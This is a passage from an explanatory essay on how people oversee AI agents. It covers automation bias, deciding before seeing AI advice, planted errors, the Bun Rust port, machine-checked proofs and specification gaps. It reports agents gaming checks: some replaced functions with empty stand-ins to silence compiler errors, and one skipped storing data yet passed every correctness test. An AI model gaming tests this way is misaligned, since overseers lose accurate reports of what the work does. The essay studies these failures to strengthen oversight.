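The new display seems to have helped people find errors faster, but not find more of them. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. With so few participants, even the differences in time and confidence could be due to chance.

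If the rise in confidence is real, it is a problem, because someone who feels unsure may look again or ask a colleague. The researchers added a green tick to the display by hand for each requirement that the agent reported as completed, even when the report was wrong.

The list of assumptions may still help with work like the furniture report. An accountant who reads "assumes that van costs belong under general transport" might remember the owner's call. Participants praised the assumptions and sometimes used them to find errors, though a list can include only the assumptions its author has noticed.

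### Deciding before seeing the advice

Once people have seen an AI's answer, they may find it hard to form their own. Some researchers therefore have people commit to an answer first. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar methods on 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. The methods made people less likely to accept wrong advice than showing them the AI's advice and an explanation did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance the most. Mitchell and colleagues see a tension here between satisfying users and preserving oversight.

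Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. In 2022 Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. The kidney specialists who rejected so much good advice in the GPT-5 trial had also answered first.

A commitment may not last either. In the farming cooperative experiment, analysts who had already stated a preference changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

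Deciding first also doesn't save any attention if the person has to do the whole task before seeing the AI's version. A firm could ask people to decide first only on the few choices where it wants an independent opinion. For example, the accountant could write down how cautiously to value the unsold stock, which takes a minute, and leave the rest of the report to the agent.

### False bombs in real luggage

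Airports have long used planted errors to keep people alert. In a practice called threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds or lets the bag pass, the software reveals that the threat was false. The airport can calculate each screener's miss rate, and screeners see threats far more often than they otherwise would.

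In laboratory experiments in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short periods of practice in which targets were common and the computer told them when they had missed one. The volunteers then continued to search well through periods when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 10 real errors and a firm plants 90 more. If reviewers behave like the volunteers in Wolfe's luggage experiment, their miss rate falls from 30% to 16%, and they miss between one and two real errors instead of three. But they also spend time catching about 76 planted errors and miss about 14, which somebody has to remove before the drafts go out. Airport software adds false bombs only to the X-ray image, so nobody has to remove anything from the bag.

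Inserted images also test only the person at the screen. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover government testers got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport staff in 67 of 70 attempts, although those airports used inserted images. In one case, a tester set off an alarm, but the officer who searched the tester did not find the fake bomb. Similarly, a law firm that planted false citations could measure whether its lawyers look up cases, but not whether they notice a weak argument.

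### One engineer and a million lines

With all these remedies, someone still has to read the work, or at least the doubtful part. If software can test whether the work is right, people may not have to read most of it.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude as it translated all of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust, in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. The translation added about a million lines. A person reading 500 lines an hour would need about a working year to read them once.

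Three kinds of check replaced most of that reading. The Rust compiler rejected code that broke the language's rules, and the agents worked through about 16,000 of its error messages. Bun's test suite, with more than a million checks, then tested whether the program behaved as the old version was supposed to. The tests were in a third language, so they could run unchanged on both versions. Finally, at least two AI reviewers examined each change. They saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. In one case they found that code which compiled and looked plausible would release the same memory twice.

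Sumner focused mainly on the process. Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions instead of their code. For example, when some agents got rid of compiler errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, Sumner edited the instructions, and the agents stopped doing this within a few hours. One such correction can prevent the same mistake in hundreds of files, so supervision work grows with the number of different mistakes rather than the number of lines of code.

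Sumner also read a lot of the code alongside the original and, before merging it, confirmed that the tests were really running. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do it.

The port introduced 19 known faults that got past every check, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line worked during testing but not for users, because Rust removes that kind of line from finished releases. In another, an agent left in a temporary number that lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

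Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. Users may still find more faults. The project was unusually easy to check because a working program already existed to copy. By contrast, software can't check the agent's draft of this year's furniture report against an earlier version, because there isn't one.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

A formal proof can cover every input in a defined range, while tests cover only the inputs that someone or some program has tried. Such proofs used to take experts years to write, so few projects had them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

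The libraries came from a Google project that tests software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the project's small test programs. They guarantee that each program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a particular type of processor and operating system.

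The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) would take a person about 180 working years to read at 500 lines an hour. No one needs to read them, because a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. A second AI reviewing the proof, by contrast, may accept a plausible mistake.

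However, a proof guarantees only what its statement covers. An image library that always returned a blank picture could satisfy a proof that it never crashes. A proof's assumptions can also be wrong. Researchers found bugs in verified parts of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. One arose because the specification had left something out, and another because of a false axiom.

Software that is only partly verified can also give wrong results because of its unverified code. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticises the company Cryspen over a verified cryptographic library that gave wrong outputs because a component it relied on was faulty. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan writes about the need to state precisely what verified code guarantees. Users who cannot read the proof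 have to rely on that statement.

### What to prove, and whether the client wants it

When proofs take little effort to produce, the human work shifts to stating what to prove. When the company Succinct tried using Claude to formalise a piece of mathematics, people had to compare the definitions and theorem statements with the original paper line by line. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that preparing these definitions and statements became the main human bottleneck. Most of the time went into revising Claude's definitions until they were easy to read. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, also conclude that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models, although their company sells help with that work.

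Reading a few pages of definitions is far less work than reading millions of lines of proof, but it is harder to know whether the definitions leave out something important. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* divides this problem into two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between the written requirements and what people want. The model gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in the checks and those in the real world.

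The paper describes an agent that had to speed up a program for storing data. The agent's version was six times as fast because it did not store the data at all. It still passed every correctness test because the test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program could regenerate each value when asked for it. The requirement gap was that nobody had written down that a storage program must store what its users give it. The model gap was that real users' data would not follow the pattern. More realistic test data would have exposed this trick but would not have added the missing requirement.

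People often can't list their requirements in advance, because they discover some only when they see a result. A manager may not realise that refunds need approval until an agent has paid the first one of more than a thousand dollars. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study also changed their goals as the agent worked, and one decided that five of the six relevant recipes were probably good enough.

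At the accounting firm, software can check that the furniture report's totals agree and that every figure matches an entry in the ledgers. Once the accountant writes down that van costs need their own line, software can check that in every later report too. But the owner has since changed lenders, so somebody has to find out whether the rule still makes sense. Automatic checks leave the accountant more time to do that.

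### Proposals for supporting overseers

Mitchell and colleagues propose a broader set of remedies for people who oversee AI agents. Developers are responsible for some of these, and the firms that use the agents are responsible for others. The table gives examples from their six categories, with the evidence for each.

| Category | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Record a view before seeing the agent's; answer questions such as what would change your mind | Experiments on deciding first, with mixed results |
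| Decision design | Limit what needs approval; review related actions together; check automatically first | Simulations of selective expert help; single projects such as Bun |
| Behavioural monitoring | Plant errors; watch for faster reviews with no fall in approvals | Planted errors in laboratories and airports |
| Training | Do some work without AI; learn what errors to expect | Courses have helped in some ways but not removed automation bias |
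| Workload | Breaks, shared shifts, rotation between tasks | A simulator experiment on returning a task to people |
| Role design | Choose competent reviewers who gain nothing from approving; drop volume targets | Mostly models and theory |

In a 1996 simulator experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had volunteers monitor an automated engine system while doing other tasks. The volunteers missed many of its failures during the first 40 minutes. Some then ran the engine task by hand for ten minutes and caught significantly more failures afterwards. This suggests that briefly doing the work by hand can restore attention within a session, but it doesn't show whether regular practice preserves a skill for years.

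Some of the paper's proposals are new and have not been tested directly. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Another is to check whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires. Reports could change this way without anyone intending it if developers train agents on approvals from people who have stopped reading carefully.

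Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several remedies together because they don't think any single one is enough, but nobody has tested the whole set. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy whatever is measured instead of reviewing better. A reviewer who knows they are being timed could leave each draft open for ten minutes without reading it.

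Most existing experiments also differ greatly from this kind of work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that research on oversight consists mostly of conceptual arguments and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. A one-hour laboratory study can test whether a display helps people find an error, but not whether they will still use it carefully after six months.

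Preserving skill also uses some of the attention that the other remedies save. Suppose a furniture report takes the accountant three days by hand and half a day with the agent. If the accountant does one report in ten by hand to stay in practice, the average time per report rises from half a day to three-quarters of a day, and the accountant finishes a third fewer reports in the same time.
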